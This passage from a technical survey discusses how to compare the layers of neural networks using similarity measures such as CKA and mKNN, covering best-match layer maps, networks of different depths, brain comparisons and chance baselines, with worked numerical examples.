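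A directional measure produces two grids of layer-by-layer scores, one for predicting network B from network A and one for predicting A from B. A researcher can look for the best match in each row or in each column of either grid, so the same two networks have four possible layer maps.

### Searching by row and by column

A symmetric measure such as CKA produces only one grid. Here is the invented grid from the first section again, now with the highest score in each column in bold.

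| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | **0.80** | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A2 | 0.62 | **0.84** | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| A3 | 0.45 | 0.78 | **0.76** | **0.74** |

Searching from B to A matches B1 to A1, B2 to A2, and both B3 and B4 to A3, which keeps the layers in order. Searching from A to B matched all three of A's layers to B2. Someone who searched only from B would conclude that the networks go through similar stages in the same order, while someone who searched only from A would conclude that everything in A resembles one layer of B.

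The two directions differ because one search compares scores along a row and the other compares them down a column. A3's best match is B2, because 0.78 is the highest score in A3's row. B2's best match is A2, which scores 0.84 in the same column. Only A2 and B2 are each other's best match. Leaving ties aside, the highest score in a grid always belongs to such a mutual pair, so the two searches agree on at least one match. They can't agree on every match if the networks differ in depth. Here B has four layers and A has three, so at least two of B's layers must have the same best match.

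Small differences in the scores can also change which layers match. If we lower the scores of A1 and A3 with B2 by 0.03 each, A's layers match B1, B2 and B3 in order, but the average best score falls only from 0.813 to 0.80.

### How often matches pile up

Shah and Khosla report that best matching often leaves many layers unused while one or a few receive most of the matches. To measure this, they place each layer at its relative depth, from 0 to 1, and score the map as 1 minus the average depth gap between matched layers. A perfectly ordered map between equally deep networks scores 1. Choosing targets at random scores about two thirds, and matching every layer to the first target, or every layer to the last, scores 0.50. On the invented grid, the map from A to B scores 0.61 and the map from B to A scores 0.88.

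Shah and Khosla computed this for best matches under a soft matching of units. Four of their six pairs of language models scored between 0.59 and 0.67, no better than random choice. The other two scored 0.80 and 0.93. Ten pairs of vision transformers scored between 0.50 and 0.88. When they also fitted a rotation for each pair of layers, all ten scored exactly 0.50. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that every source layer had the same best match, a layer at one end of the target.

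For the visual cortex, best matching made mistakes but largely recovered the expected order. Their numbers don't support their claim that it failed to produce a structured map for any pair of people. With seven regions, placing one region one step out of order lowers the score by 1/42, to 0.98, and four of the six pairs scored 0.98. The other two each scored 0.93, which corresponds to three steps of error in total.

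In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) found that the best matches between vision networks trained on ImageNet followed layer order even more closely. This held under both Procrustes and soft matching, including between different architectures. Thobani and colleagues found an exception among simulated networks that differed only in their random initialization, where soft matching rated layer 2 as more similar to layer 4 than to layer 3. Best matching can therefore produce pile-ups, but it doesn't always.

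### Why one layer attracts many matches

Shah and Khosla suggest that a wide layer can resemble every layer it is compared with, because its many dimensions let it fit many different patterns. They present this as a theoretical argument and don't test it separately. Kornblith and colleagues' proof supports it for measures that are invariant to every invertible linear map. But width can't explain why one layer of a transformer matches better than another, because the layers of a single transformer normally all have the same number of units.

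Layers of equal width can still differ in effective dimensionality, which Kostousov and colleagues define as (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². The layer described earlier, with one component at λ = 100 and 50 at λ = 1, has 51 components but an effective dimensionality of only 2.2. With linear predictivity, the type of layer favored as a match depends on the direction of the regression. If each candidate predicts a fixed layer, candidates with many well-represented dimensions have an advantage. If the fixed layer predicts each candidate, low-dimensional candidates are easier to predict. In Kostousov and colleagues' networks, effective dimensionality fell as the neurons became better at predicting the units. This supports a role for dimensionality in the asymmetry of regression, but it isn't a test of which layers are favored as matches.

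CKA can match several layers of one network to the same layer of another when the layers share a dominant direction. Suppose A has three layers, each with λ = 4 on a component common to all of them and λ = 3 on a component of its own. For each of these layers, B has a counterpart with λ = 1 on the common component and λ = 4 on that layer's own component. B also has a fourth layer with only the common component.

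| Layer in B | CKA with a given layer of A |
|---|---|
| Its counterpart | 0.78 |
| The layer with only the common component | **0.80** |
| Another layer's counterpart | 0.19 |

All three layers of A match best with the layer of B that contains only the common component, although each has a counterpart in B containing everything it represents. When the search runs from B to A, each counterpart matches the correct layer, with a score of 0.78 against 0.19 for the others. The example shows only that shared directions can cause several layers to match the same one. Shah and Khosla's experiments don't separate this cause from the others.

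Kornblith and colleagues' deepened network gives more direct evidence of near-ties, because many of its layers resemble the last one. A layer in another network that matches one of these will score almost as well with the rest, so slight differences determine which layer scores highest. However, near-ties probably don't mean that neighbouring layers are interchangeable. In the maps that Sudakov and colleagues trained between language models, each target layer usually drew on a band of neighbouring source layers, and restricting it to one source layer made every retrieval measure worse. The restriction should have made no difference if the neighbours had been exact copies.

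The scores of 0.50 with rotation may simply result from differences in activation size. As written, Shah and Khosla's formula compares layers by squared error and doesn't correct for these differences. Such an error can be lower for targets with small activations, which is why a dead layer scored better than a tripled copy in the earlier example. Unless they rescaled the layers beforehand, every source layer could match best to the same small target, whatever that target represents.

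### Five summaries of one grid

Someone ranking networks needs a single number for each pair. The table gives five common summaries for A and B. It also includes a network C, whose three layers each score 0.80 with the corresponding layer of A and 0.50 with the other two.

| Summary | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean best match, searching from A | **0.813** | 0.80 |
| Mean best match, searching from the other network | 0.785 | **0.80** |
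| Highest score in the grid | **0.84** | 0.80 |
| Last layer with last layer | 0.74 | **0.80** |
| Layers at equal relative depth | 0.77 | **0.80** |

B is closer to A by two of the summaries, and C is closer by the other three.

The mean best match from A can be high when a single layer of B matches every layer of A well. Deleting B1, B3 and B4 would leave it at 0.813 and raise the mean from B to 0.84. Adding layers to B cannot lower the mean from A, because each layer of A can still be matched to the same layer as before. The mean from B includes layers that are not the best match for any layer of A, but it depends on how many layers of each kind B has. Three extra copies of B4 would lower it from 0.785 to 0.766.

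The highest score is symmetric, but it depends on only one of the twelve entries and tends to rise by chance as the grid gets larger. Comparing the last layers' representations requires no search, but it does not measure how the networks computed them.

Pairing layers at equal relative depth also avoids the search, but it requires a rule for layers that fall between two others. A2 lies midway between B2 and B3, so the table uses the average of its scores with them. Using B2 alone would give 0.793, and using B3 alone would give 0.747. Although the rule is arbitrary, Sudakov and colleagues found that maps based on relative depth beat maps based on CKA on all their retrieval measures. Their CKA maps blended all the source layers, with more weight on those with higher scores, so the result is not direct evidence against picking the single best layer.

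Averaging scores over layers can also hide that different layers match different networks best. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) used an artificial network in place of the brain and tried to identify its architecture from six candidates. For each layer of that network, they took each candidate's highest regression score across all its layers. The correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For instance, some layers of ResNet18 matched CORnet-S best, which would wrongly suggest that ResNet18 has recurrent connections. With CKA, the correct architecture always scored highest, though sometimes only narrowly.

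Another way to get a single score is to pool the units of all layers into one large layer per network. Shah and Khosla did this for the visual cortex. Linear predictivity between people was 0.29 to 0.31 when they pooled all seven regions, compared with 0.18 to 0.24 when each region used only its best match. The pooled score still depends on which network predicts the other, and it doesn't show whether early regions correspond to early regions.

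### Why a mean of best matches is not a distance

Averaging the two directions, as Thobani and colleagues do for single layers, makes a network score symmetric. For A and B the average is 0.799. But a distance between networks should also satisfy the triangle inequality, and the mean of best matches can violate it even when the distance between layers is a metric.

In a hypothetical example, network P contains only layer p, network R contains only layer q, and network Q contains both. The Procrustes angle between p and q is 60°.

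| Networks | From first to second | From second to first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0° | 30° | 15° |
| Q and R | 30° | 0° | 15° |
| P and R | 60° | 60° | 60° |

P is 15° from Q and Q is 15° from R, yet P is 60° from R. Q is close to both because P and R each have a perfect match in Q, but in different layers. A clustering algorithm might therefore put P and R in the same group even though they have nothing in common beyond their resemblance to Q.

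The mean also ignores layer order. If Q computes p and then q, and another network computes q and then p, every layer has a perfect match, so the distance is 0° in both directions.

Replacing the average with the largest best-match distance in either direction gives the Hausdorff distance, which satisfies the triangle inequality. In the example, all three pairs of networks are 60° apart by this measure. However, a single unusual layer can determine the score for the whole network, and the order of the layers still has no effect.

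### Networks as paths

In *Neural Networks as Paths Through the Space of Representations*, Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022) preserve the order of layers by treating a network as a path. Each layer is a point, and a segment connects it to the next layer. They measure the distance between two points mainly by the arccosine of linear CKA. This places every layer on a sphere, because dividing a centered Gram matrix by its Frobenius norm gives it length 1.

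The path begins at the input pixels and heads for the correct labels, written as a table with one column per class. Let K and L be the normalized Gram matrices of the pixels and the labels, and let Ω be the angle between them. The shortest route between them passes through the points

G(t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) K + sin(tΩ) L]/sin Ω,

where t runs from 0 to 1. For each layer, Lange and colleagues find the nearest point on this route, which shows how much progress the network has made towards the labels. They also measure the layer's distance from each end, the angle between successive steps, and the angle between each step and the direction of the labels.

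These quantities don't require matching layers. Networks trained on the same task share the same pixels and labels, so researchers can compute one curve per network and compare the curves. Lange and colleagues did this for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 test images. The curves for wide and deep ResNets, which have residual connections, were nearly the same when plotted against relative depth. For VGG networks, which lack these connections, progress depended more on a layer's absolute position.

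None of the networks took a direct route to the labels. Successive steps were nearly at right angles, and for every 0.1 radians (about 6°) a step moved towards the labels, it moved about 0.3 radians (17°) sideways. Chance doesn't fully explain these angles, because although random directions in a space with many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, the angles moved closer to 90° during training. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that their distances may not reflect how hard it is to compute one representation from another.

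Treating each network's layers as a path gives them an order and common reference points, and describes what each step contributes, but it doesn't give a distance between networks. Two paths could have identical progress, angles and distances from both ends, yet pass through different representations because they bend to opposite sides of the shortest route. Detecting this requires comparing the paths point by point, which again requires deciding how to match the layers of one network to those of the other.

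### The question best matching does answer

Best matching, which takes the highest score, is a reasonable way to find out whether B contains anything like a given layer of A. Neuroscientists ask this question when they look for the network layer that best predicts a brain region. It doesn't matter here if other layers of A share the same match or if some layers of B go unused.

The asymmetry is informative for this purpose. In the example of P and Q, the distances of 0° in one direction and 30° in the other show that Q contains everything in P and more. Averaging them to 15° loses that information. Likewise, Thobani and colleagues argue that mapping the brain to a network can reveal spurious features in the network that the usual mapping, from network to brain, can miss.

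A layer map from a one-way search is misleading when someone reads it as a correspondence between stages of processing. A correspondence has to hold in both directions, so a researcher should at least run both searches and check which pairs of layers are each other's best match. In the invented grid, only A2 and B2 meet this condition.

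## Networks of different depths

Suppose network A has 12 layers and network B has 40. No one-to-one pairing can cover all of B, so a researcher first has to decide what counts as a correct match.

One approach matches layers that are the same fraction of the way through their networks. Layer i of a network with n layers has relative depth (i − 1)/(n − 1), so layer 6 of A has relative depth 5/11, which corresponds to position 18.7 in B, between layers 18 and 19. Only A's first and last layers land exactly on a layer of B. Defining relative depth as i/n instead would match layer 6 of A to layer 20 of B. Relative-depth matching is correct if both networks process their input at a steady rate across layers, or at least speed up and slow down at the same relative depths.

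B might instead use several layers to do what A does in one. Layer 6 of A then corresponds to a run of layers in B, three or four if each layer of A matches a run of about the same length.

B may also compute the features of layer 6 in widely separated layers, for example colour in layer 9 and texture in layer 20, and never represent them together in one layer. No single layer of B then matches layer 6.

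### A layer split across two others

Suppose layer 6 of network A has two units, f and g. Network B computes f in layer 9, alongside an unrelated feature p, and g in layer 20, alongside an unrelated feature q. By layer 20, B has already used f and no longer represents it. A third network, C, also has f in layer 9, but none of its layers contains g. All features have equal variance and are uncorrelated.

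| Compared with layer 6 of A | Features | Linear CKA | R² for predicting layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, layer 9 | f, p | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B, layer 20 | g, q | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B, layers 9 and 20 pooled | f, p, g, q | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| C, layer 9 | f, r | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C, layers 9 and 20 pooled | f, r, s, t | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The best score is 0.50 in both networks, although B contains all of layer 6's information and C lacks half of it. Pooling the two layers distinguishes the networks, because a linear map can then recover both f and g from B but not from C. CKA rises only to 0.71 for the pooled layers because p and q lower the score.

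The best score falls further when the features are split across more layers. If layer 6 has k features and each appears in a different layer of B with k − 1 unrelated ones, the best CKA is 1/k. CKA can also give a worse layer a higher score. Suppose B has another layer with a single unit that responds to the sum of f and g. This layer's CKA with layer 6 is 0.71, which is higher than that of layers 9 and 20, although f and g can't be recovered separately from the unit's response.

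Residual connections lessen the problem because they tend to carry earlier features forward. If B still has f in layer 20, that layer contains f, g and q. Its CKA with layer 6 is 0.82, and it predicts layer 6 perfectly.

Pooling also helps distinguish a run from a split. In a run of near-copies, one layer predicts layer 6 about as well as all of them together, whereas in a split, adding layers improves the prediction on held-out inputs. Sudakov and colleagues found that retrieval got worse when each target layer could draw on only one source layer, which suggests at least some splitting between language models. Shah and Khosla report that one layer of a shallow network often spreads over several neighbouring layers of a deeper one, but their joint plans fix how much of every layer must be used, which forces some of that spreading.

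### Similar order in language models

The most extensive evidence that layer order is preserved between networks of different depths comes from language models. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 open-weight models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. They gave every model the same 2,048 web texts and recorded the last token's activations at the end of each layer. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other using mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN), with k = 10 and cosine distance.

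One example uses a text about ice climbing. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agree on seven of its ten nearest neighbours, many of which end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma agree on six of ten. But layers 10 and 30 of Llama have no neighbours in common for this text, so the neighbours the two models share at the earlier depth are all different from those they share at the later one.

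The score grids show the same pattern on a larger scale, with a band of high scores running from the first layers of both models to the last. To test for the band, Wolfram and Schein needed a definition of the diagonal that works for rectangular grids. If the deeper model has n layers and the shallower one m, they count layer i of the deeper model and layer j of the shallower one as on the diagonal when

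j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m.

The mean score was higher on the diagonal than off it for every pair of models. Neighbouring entries in a grid are not independent, so each grid was also cut into 5-by-5 blocks, and the blocks were shuffled 100,000 times with replacement to count how often the shuffled grid had as large a difference. The highest p-value for any pair was 0.005, or 0.015 with 10-by-10 blocks.

This is strong evidence for a shared order but much weaker evidence for relative-depth matching, because the diagonal gets very wide when the depths differ. It contains m(n − m + 1) of the grid's mn entries, which is 26% of the grid for models with 42 and 32 layers, 61% for 80 and 32, and 81% for 80 and 16. The ice-climbing example shows how loose this definition is. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so Gemma's layer 13 is at the same relative depth as Llama's layer 10. Gemma's layer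 20 is at the very edge of the diagonal.

Wolfram and Schein also compare relative depths directly, and report that the most similar layers are always at roughly proportional depths. This is hard to reconcile with their description of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, which has 32. In that description, the early layers appear to correspond almost one to one, the middle layers of Llama appear compressed into a few layers of Mistral, and the late layers all resemble each other. Wolfram and Schein add that the first 15 to 20 layers generally correspond one to one across models, but proportional matching would pair layer 15 of Mistral with layer 37 of Llama.

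They suggest that models of any size need about the same number of layers to parse their input, while the middle layers do more abstract work that a small model can shorten or skip. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the layer maps that Sudakov and colleagues trained between language models. Much of the weight in those maps lay near the line of equal relative depth, but when the models differed in depth, the pattern curved around the middle of the network. Maps involving Gemma were less clear, so the shape of the correspondence may depend on the pair of models.

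The diagonal also depends on the inputs. When Wolfram and Schein replaced the web texts with random strings of 100 characters, the models still shared many neighbours, but the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers all resembled each other because they grouped strings by their last few characters, and the middle layers of different models had little in common. A best match computed on such inputs could pair an early layer with a late one. When one model received English texts and the other received German translations, the diagonal was present but weak.

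Fine-tuning can disrupt the match between two models' layers at only some depths. An instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B matched the original model at all depths on web text, but its late layers were much less similar to the original's on prompts that tested instruction-following.

### Similar order in convolutional networks

Kapoor and colleagues provide the corresponding evidence for image classifiers. They studied ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19, whose names give their nominal depths, and compared every layer of each network with every layer of the others. The best matches followed layer order under both Procrustes and soft matching. Soft matching compares individual units, while Procrustes ignores how the layer is rotated, so the order is unlikely to result from one measure's invariances.

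The order of the best matches could still come partly from how the study sampled the layers. To save computation, Kapoor and colleagues kept only the value at the centre of each channel's grid. In an early layer, that value depends on a small patch in the middle of the picture, and in later layers the patch grows. Two layers with patches of about the same size would match more easily than two with patches of different sizes, whatever else they compute. This would tend to put the best matches in order of depth in any pair of convolutional networks.

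Training raised the mean Procrustes score between networks of the same design by 145% in the first half of the network and by 494% in the second half. Nearly all of this gain came in the first pass through the training images, well before accuracy levelled off. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the match comes mostly from image statistics and network design, not from the networks arriving at the same final solution.

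The similarity scores also fell with depth, whereas Wolfram and Schein found language models about equally similar at every depth. On 17 sets of unfamiliar, altered images, the early layers of two networks stayed as similar as before, but the later layers became less similar. A layer map for convolutional networks is therefore more reliable near the input than near the output.

### Where proportional matching breaks down

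Matching by relative depth can pair the wrong layers even when two networks come from the same family. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are built from small groups of layers called residual blocks, arranged in four stages. ResNet-50 has 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks per stage, and ResNet-101 has 3, 4, 23 and 3, so all the extra depth is in the third stage. Block 7 is the last block of the second stage in both networks, and its output has the same grid size and number of channels in each. Relative-depth matching would instead pair block 7 of ResNet-50 with block 14 of ResNet-101, which is well into the third stage.

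Layer matching also depends on what counts as a layer. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) recorded activations at every intermediate step in ResNets and computed linear CKA between all pairs of steps within one network. The similarity grids looked like checkerboards because activations recorded just after a residual connection resembled each other more than they resembled those inside the blocks. A search for the most similar step that includes both kinds can therefore return a more distant step instead of an adjacent one.

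Their main finding was that as they made networks wider or deeper, a long run of consecutive layers developed nearly identical representations by CKA, usually in the last two stages. They called this the block structure, where "block" means a square of high scores in the grid, not a residual block. It also appeared in smaller networks when they cut the training data, so it depends on a network's capacity relative to its data, not on size alone. Networks without residual connections had it too.

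The high scores came from a single principal component that held most of the variance in each of these layers and passed from one to the next almost unchanged. CKA then mostly reflects that component, as in the earlier example of two layers that scored 0.995 because they shared one large component. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component, the run of high scores nearly disappeared. They could also delete some of these layers from the network with little loss of accuracy.

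The block structure was unique to each network. Layers outside it often resembled the corresponding layers of networks with other widths and depths, but layers inside it had no good counterpart in other networks, although matching by relative depth would still assign them one. The block's size and position also varied between random initializations, so two large networks of identical design may not line up layer by layer, even though small ones usually do.

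A 2022 follow-up by the same three researchers, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the dominant component to a small group of images that activate the layers very strongly. These images share some simple property, such as background colour, and the group changes from one random start to the next. The choice of measure therefore matters, because CKA gives great weight to a few extreme inputs, whereas mKNN counts every input once. If 20 of 2,048 texts had enormous activations, they could dominate CKA but would directly affect only about 1% of the neighbour lists.

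This may partly explain why Wolfram and Schein found a diagonal in models far larger than these ResNets. Another possible reason is that language models may lack the surplus capacity that produces the block structure, because developers train them on vast amounts of text. Comparing CKA and mKNN on the same language models would help separate the two explanations.

Vision transformers pose a further difficulty because their layers resemble each other more than those of a convolutional network do. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) report this finding in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* They attribute it to self-attention, which lets even early layers combine information from the whole image, and to residual connections, which carry features strongly from lower layers to higher ones.

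A feature that depends on the whole image can appear early in a transformer, but in a convolutional network it can appear only once the receptive fields are large enough, so the same feature may sit at quite different relative depths in the two networks. When all of a transformer's layers are similar, many layer pairs also get nearly equal scores. This may have contributed to the poorly ordered maps that Shah and Khosla obtained between vision transformers in 2025.

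Uniform layers aren't necessarily interchangeable, though. The vision models in the 2025 scene-viewing study *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* were all vision transformers, and their early and late layers matched different parts of the brain.

### The visual cortex as a shorter hierarchy

Researchers can test for ordered matches by comparing a network's layers with areas of the visual cortex. Visual signals reach area V1 first and pass through V2 and V4 to higher areas that respond to objects. A network may have ten times as many layers as this sequence has areas. V2 and V4 also have no accepted relative depth, because the areas differ in size and are connected in both directions. Most studies therefore test whether later layers match later areas, not whether the matches occur at the same relative depth.

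Early studies supported matching network layers to visual areas in order. Güçlü and van Gerven (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, predicted each voxel's response from each layer of an eight-layer convolutional network and assigned the voxel to the layer that predicted it best. On average, the assigned layer rose from V1 to the higher areas. Cichy and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Deep Neural Networks to Spatio-Temporal Cortical Dynamics of Human Visual Object Recognition*, found a similar order with RSA. They also recorded the brain's magnetic fields, which give precise timing, and found that later layers matched later responses.

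Both studies used networks of about eight layers, and the result depended on that choice. In *Brain Hierarchy Score*, Nonaka and colleagues (2021) predicted brain activity from units and units from brain activity for 29 networks. They used these predictions to measure how well the order of each network's layers agreed with the order of visual areas. Networks that were better at recognizing images tended to have lower scores. Experiments with altered networks suggested that a single chain of layers, without side paths, was important for a high score, and most of the better classifiers no longer used that design.

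In *Reassessing Hierarchical Correspondences between Brain and Deep Networks through Direct Interface*, Sexton and Love (2022) challenged the matches, arguing that a brain region corresponds to a layer only if its activity can replace the layer's activations in the network. They translated brain activity into a layer's activations, inserted these into the network, and checked whether the remaining layers could identify the object. This is model stitching with a brain as the first network. Every region they tested along the ventral stream, the pathway from V1 to the object areas, worked best with later layers. They took this to mean that even early regions contain information about object categories, possibly because higher regions send it back.

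However, this test has its own bias toward late layers. Activations reconstructed from a brain scan are noisy, and inserting them at an early layer gives the errors many more layers in which to grow. Late layers may do better simply because they are closer to the output. The result shows that early regions carry information about categories, but V1 could still resemble early layers in most other respects.

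The scene-viewing study again used ordinary similarity scores, but with newer models and more detailed data. Its models had different numbers of layers, so it expressed each layer's depth as a percentage before averaging over models. In eight participants, the shallowest layers best matched early visual cortex, and the deepest best matched the lateral occipitotemporal cortex. In a map of the best-matching depth for each patch of cortex, depth increased from the back of the brain forward. This supports the early reports, at least for RSA.

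A ventral group of regions that responds to the layout of scenes matched a broad range of layers about equally well. The study interprets this as a sign that the group's features come from several stages of a model, like the split layer in the example above. But averaging over models could produce the same curve. If one model peaked sharply at 30% depth and another at 70%, their average curve would be broad, and the mean of their peak depths would be 50%, where neither model peaks. Curves for individual models avoid this problem because they don't require the assumption that layers at the same percentage depth are at equivalent stages.

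The same study found no such progression in language models, which received captions instead of pictures. Their scores in the lateral region were already present at the first layer, then rose and levelled off. Across models, the first-layer score correlated at 0.97 with the score at the plateau. A caption already names the objects in the scene, so a language model has no stage that corresponds to early vision, and relative depth has no clear meaning in the comparison.

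Yamins and Nayebi consider ordered matches between networks and the brain fairly general, though not universal. They discuss an apparent exception on Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by similarity to the brain. In some of the best models there, the layer matched to V2 comes after the layer matched to V4. They consider this weak evidence against a shared order because the choice of layer for V2 depends on a small set of texture images and is sensitive to which neurons were sampled. This objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to ordered matches from small datasets. If the best layers for four areas were distinct and in random order, they would match the expected order one time in 24.

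### Matching a layer with a window of layers

In their theory of how hard tasks constrain networks, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) also propose a different way to match networks of unequal depth. They compare one layer of the shallower network with a window of nearby layers in the deeper one. Units in that layer can have counterparts at different depths within the window. The score is the largest fraction of the layer's units that can each be paired with a different unit in the window whose responses are the same up to scaling.

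In the earlier example, the window from layer 9 to layer 20 of B contains both f and g, so layer 6 of A scores 1. With the same window in C, it scores 0.5. The unrelated features in B don't lower the score, because not every unit in the window needs a partner.

Yamins and Nayebi prove that such a pairing must exist under certain conditions. They take a stretch of layers from each network, and the two stretches can differ in length. They assume that a linear map with an offset carries one network's responses exactly onto the other's, without losing any dimensions, at the start of the stretches and again at the end. The layers in between don't have to match in this way, but each unit to be paired must have its own identifiable effect on the output of its stretch.

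For networks built from rectified linear units, the proof uses the points where the network's output bends. Such a unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged, so its output bends where its input crosses zero. Suppose a stretch with one layer turns a number x into max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2). This function bends at 1 and at 2. A deeper stretch that computes the same function must bend at the same two points, but one layer can produce the bend at 1 and the next layer the bend at 2.

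With many inputs, a bend is a surface instead of a point, and earlier bends can break it into several pieces. If a unit in the shallower network makes a bend and a single unit in the deeper network makes all the pieces of that bend, then under further technical conditions the two units' inputs must be the same up to scaling, which gives the one-to-one pairing.

The argument fails if several units of the deeper network each make a different piece, because the original unit would then correspond to the group and not to any single unit in it. The theorem assumes that this doesn't happen. A separate result shows that it happens only for an exceptional set of networks, if dividing a unit this way always imposes at least one extra constraint on it. Yamins and Nayebi argue that this condition is plausible for ordinary networks, whose units have separate weights, but doubtful for designs that force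 groups of units to act together.

The theorem also requires a window that contains all the right layers, but doesn't specify how to find it. A window covering the whole stretch always qualifies, but widening the window can never lower the score. In real networks, where matches are only approximate, a wider window also contains more candidates that match by chance. For a layer of 768 units, a window of four equally wide layers has 3,072 candidates, and a window of 20 layers has 15,360. A researcher would have to fix the width in advance or test the pairing on new inputs.

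Yamins and Nayebi make the more modest observation that networks of different depths often seem to have matching units at nearby but not identical depths, and that a large ResNet may spread the units of one layer in a smaller network across several layers. They give no measurements to support either claim. The layers in Wolfram and Schein's study don't test the theorem, because it covers plain chains of layers and those activations came from a transformer's residual stream. According to the same theory, individual units have no special status in that stream.

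Researchers also disagree about whether the theory's explanation is right. Yamins and Nayebi cite the ordered matches found by Kapoor and colleagues as consistent with their claim that hard tasks force networks towards the same solution. But Kapoor and colleagues present their results as a challenge to that claim, because the networks became similar before they had learned to do the task well. Both positions can hold if shared images and architecture produce the similarity early and the task then maintains it. To test this, someone could train two networks of different depths on tasks of increasing difficulty and measure, after each pass through the data, how many units of the shallower network have a counterpart in a window of fixed width.

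## Chance similarity and overfitting in the choice of the best layer

In the invented score grid, A3 matches B2 with a score of 0.78, only 0.02 ahead of B3. Four problems could undermine that match. Layers with nothing in common can score well above zero, so part of the 0.78 may be chance. B2 was also picked for having the highest of four scores, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If the measure fits a map between the layers, the map may fit chance patterns in this set of inputs. Finally, a new set of inputs might shift the scores by more than 0.02, which could easily make B3 the best match.

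Solving one of these problems usually doesn't solve the others. For example, scoring a map on new inputs shows whether it has overfitted, but the researcher may still have picked a layer that scored highest among many by chance.

### What unrelated layers score

To find a measure's chance baseline, we shuffle the inputs of one network, so that a given row no longer belongs to the same image in both networks, and average the score over all possible shuffles. The four pictures from the discussion of CKA have only 24 possible orders. Linear CKA is 0.85 in eight of them, 0.53 in another eight and 0.48 in the remaining eight, which gives an average of 0.62. The two layers' actual CKA is 0.85, a seemingly high score that a third of all orders reach.

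A general formula follows from the centered Gram matrices K and L of any two layers with n inputs. Shuffling the inputs of the second network moves the entries of L around. Averaged over all shuffles, every diagonal entry becomes tr(L)/n. The entries of a centered table sum to zero, so every other entry becomes −tr(L)/(n(n − 1)). This average table equals H · tr(L)/(n − 1), where H is the centering matrix. The numerator of CKA is therefore tr(K)tr(L)/(n − 1) on average. Shuffling doesn't change the denominator, so

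expected CKA = √(d₁d₂)/(n − 1),

where d₁ and d₂ are the effective dimensionalities of the two layers, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². Statisticians already knew this result for the RV coefficient, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, apply it to the layers of pretrained models. With 1,024 inputs and an effective dimensionality of 500 in both layers, two unrelated layers have an expected CKA of 0.49.

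The baseline is low for layers dominated by a few components. The earlier pair of layers that shared one component with λ = 100 had an effective dimensionality of 2.2, which gives a baseline of 0.002 with 1,024 inputs. Chance therefore doesn't explain why their CKA of 0.995 exaggerated how much they had in common.

For mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN), the baseline depends only on the number of neighbours, k, and the number of inputs, n. After a shuffle, each of an input's k neighbours in one network has probability k/(n − 1) of being among its k neighbours in the other. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, the baseline is 0.01. The best score between DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B, 0.143, is therefore about 15 times chance, although it looks much weaker than a CKA of 0.49. RSA with Pearson or Spearman correlation has a baseline of exactly zero, because it subtracts the mean of each list and leaves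 out the diagonal.

Although mKNN has a low chance baseline, its scores may not be comparable across studies because they depend on the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues compared vision and language models on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs, keeping k at 10. As the sets grew, the median score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the score expected by chance fell faster, so the median rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. With more inputs, the ten nearest neighbours are closer together, so matching them requires the models to agree on finer distinctions. Scores stayed nearly constant when k grew in proportion to the number of inputs, at least for k between 10 and 100.

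A chance baseline affects the choice of best layer only if it differs between candidates. The mKNN baseline is the same for every candidate, but the CKA baseline depends on the candidate's effective dimensionality. Suppose the source layer has an effective dimensionality of 200, and the two candidates have 20 and 400. With 1,024 inputs, their CKA baselines are 0.06 and 0.28. If they score 0.25 and 0.28, the search picks the second, even though its score is no better than chance and the first candidate's is four times chance.

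Chance also inflates the CKA of layers that do have something in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, consider two layers with p units each, where every unit correlates at ρ with its counterpart and with no other unit. With unlimited inputs their CKA would be ρ². With n inputs it is approximately

(ρ² + p/n)/(1 + p/n).

If ρ = 0.5, the true score is 0.25, but the score measured with 1,024 units and 1,024 inputs is 0.63. With 8,192 units and the same number of inputs, it rises to 0.92. Gröger and colleagues prove that the score approaches 1 as the number of units grows and the number of inputs stays fixed.

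### Debiased CKA

The diagonal of the Gram matrix causes much of this inflation. Each diagonal entry is an input's similarity to itself, so it is positive under any shuffle of the inputs. In the four-picture example, the diagonal contributes 60 of the 110 in CKA's numerator, and it still contributes 60 after every shuffle.

Debiased CKA removes the diagonal. Write K° and L° for the Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and 1 for a column of ones. The unbiased estimate of HSIC is

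HSICᵤ(K, L) = [tr(K°L°) + (1ᵀK°1)(1ᵀL°1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK°L°1/(n − 2)]/(n(n − 3)).

The second and third terms serve as the centering step for tables without a diagonal. Replacing HSIC with HSICᵤ throughout the CKA formula gives debiased CKA, which needs at least four inputs and can be negative.
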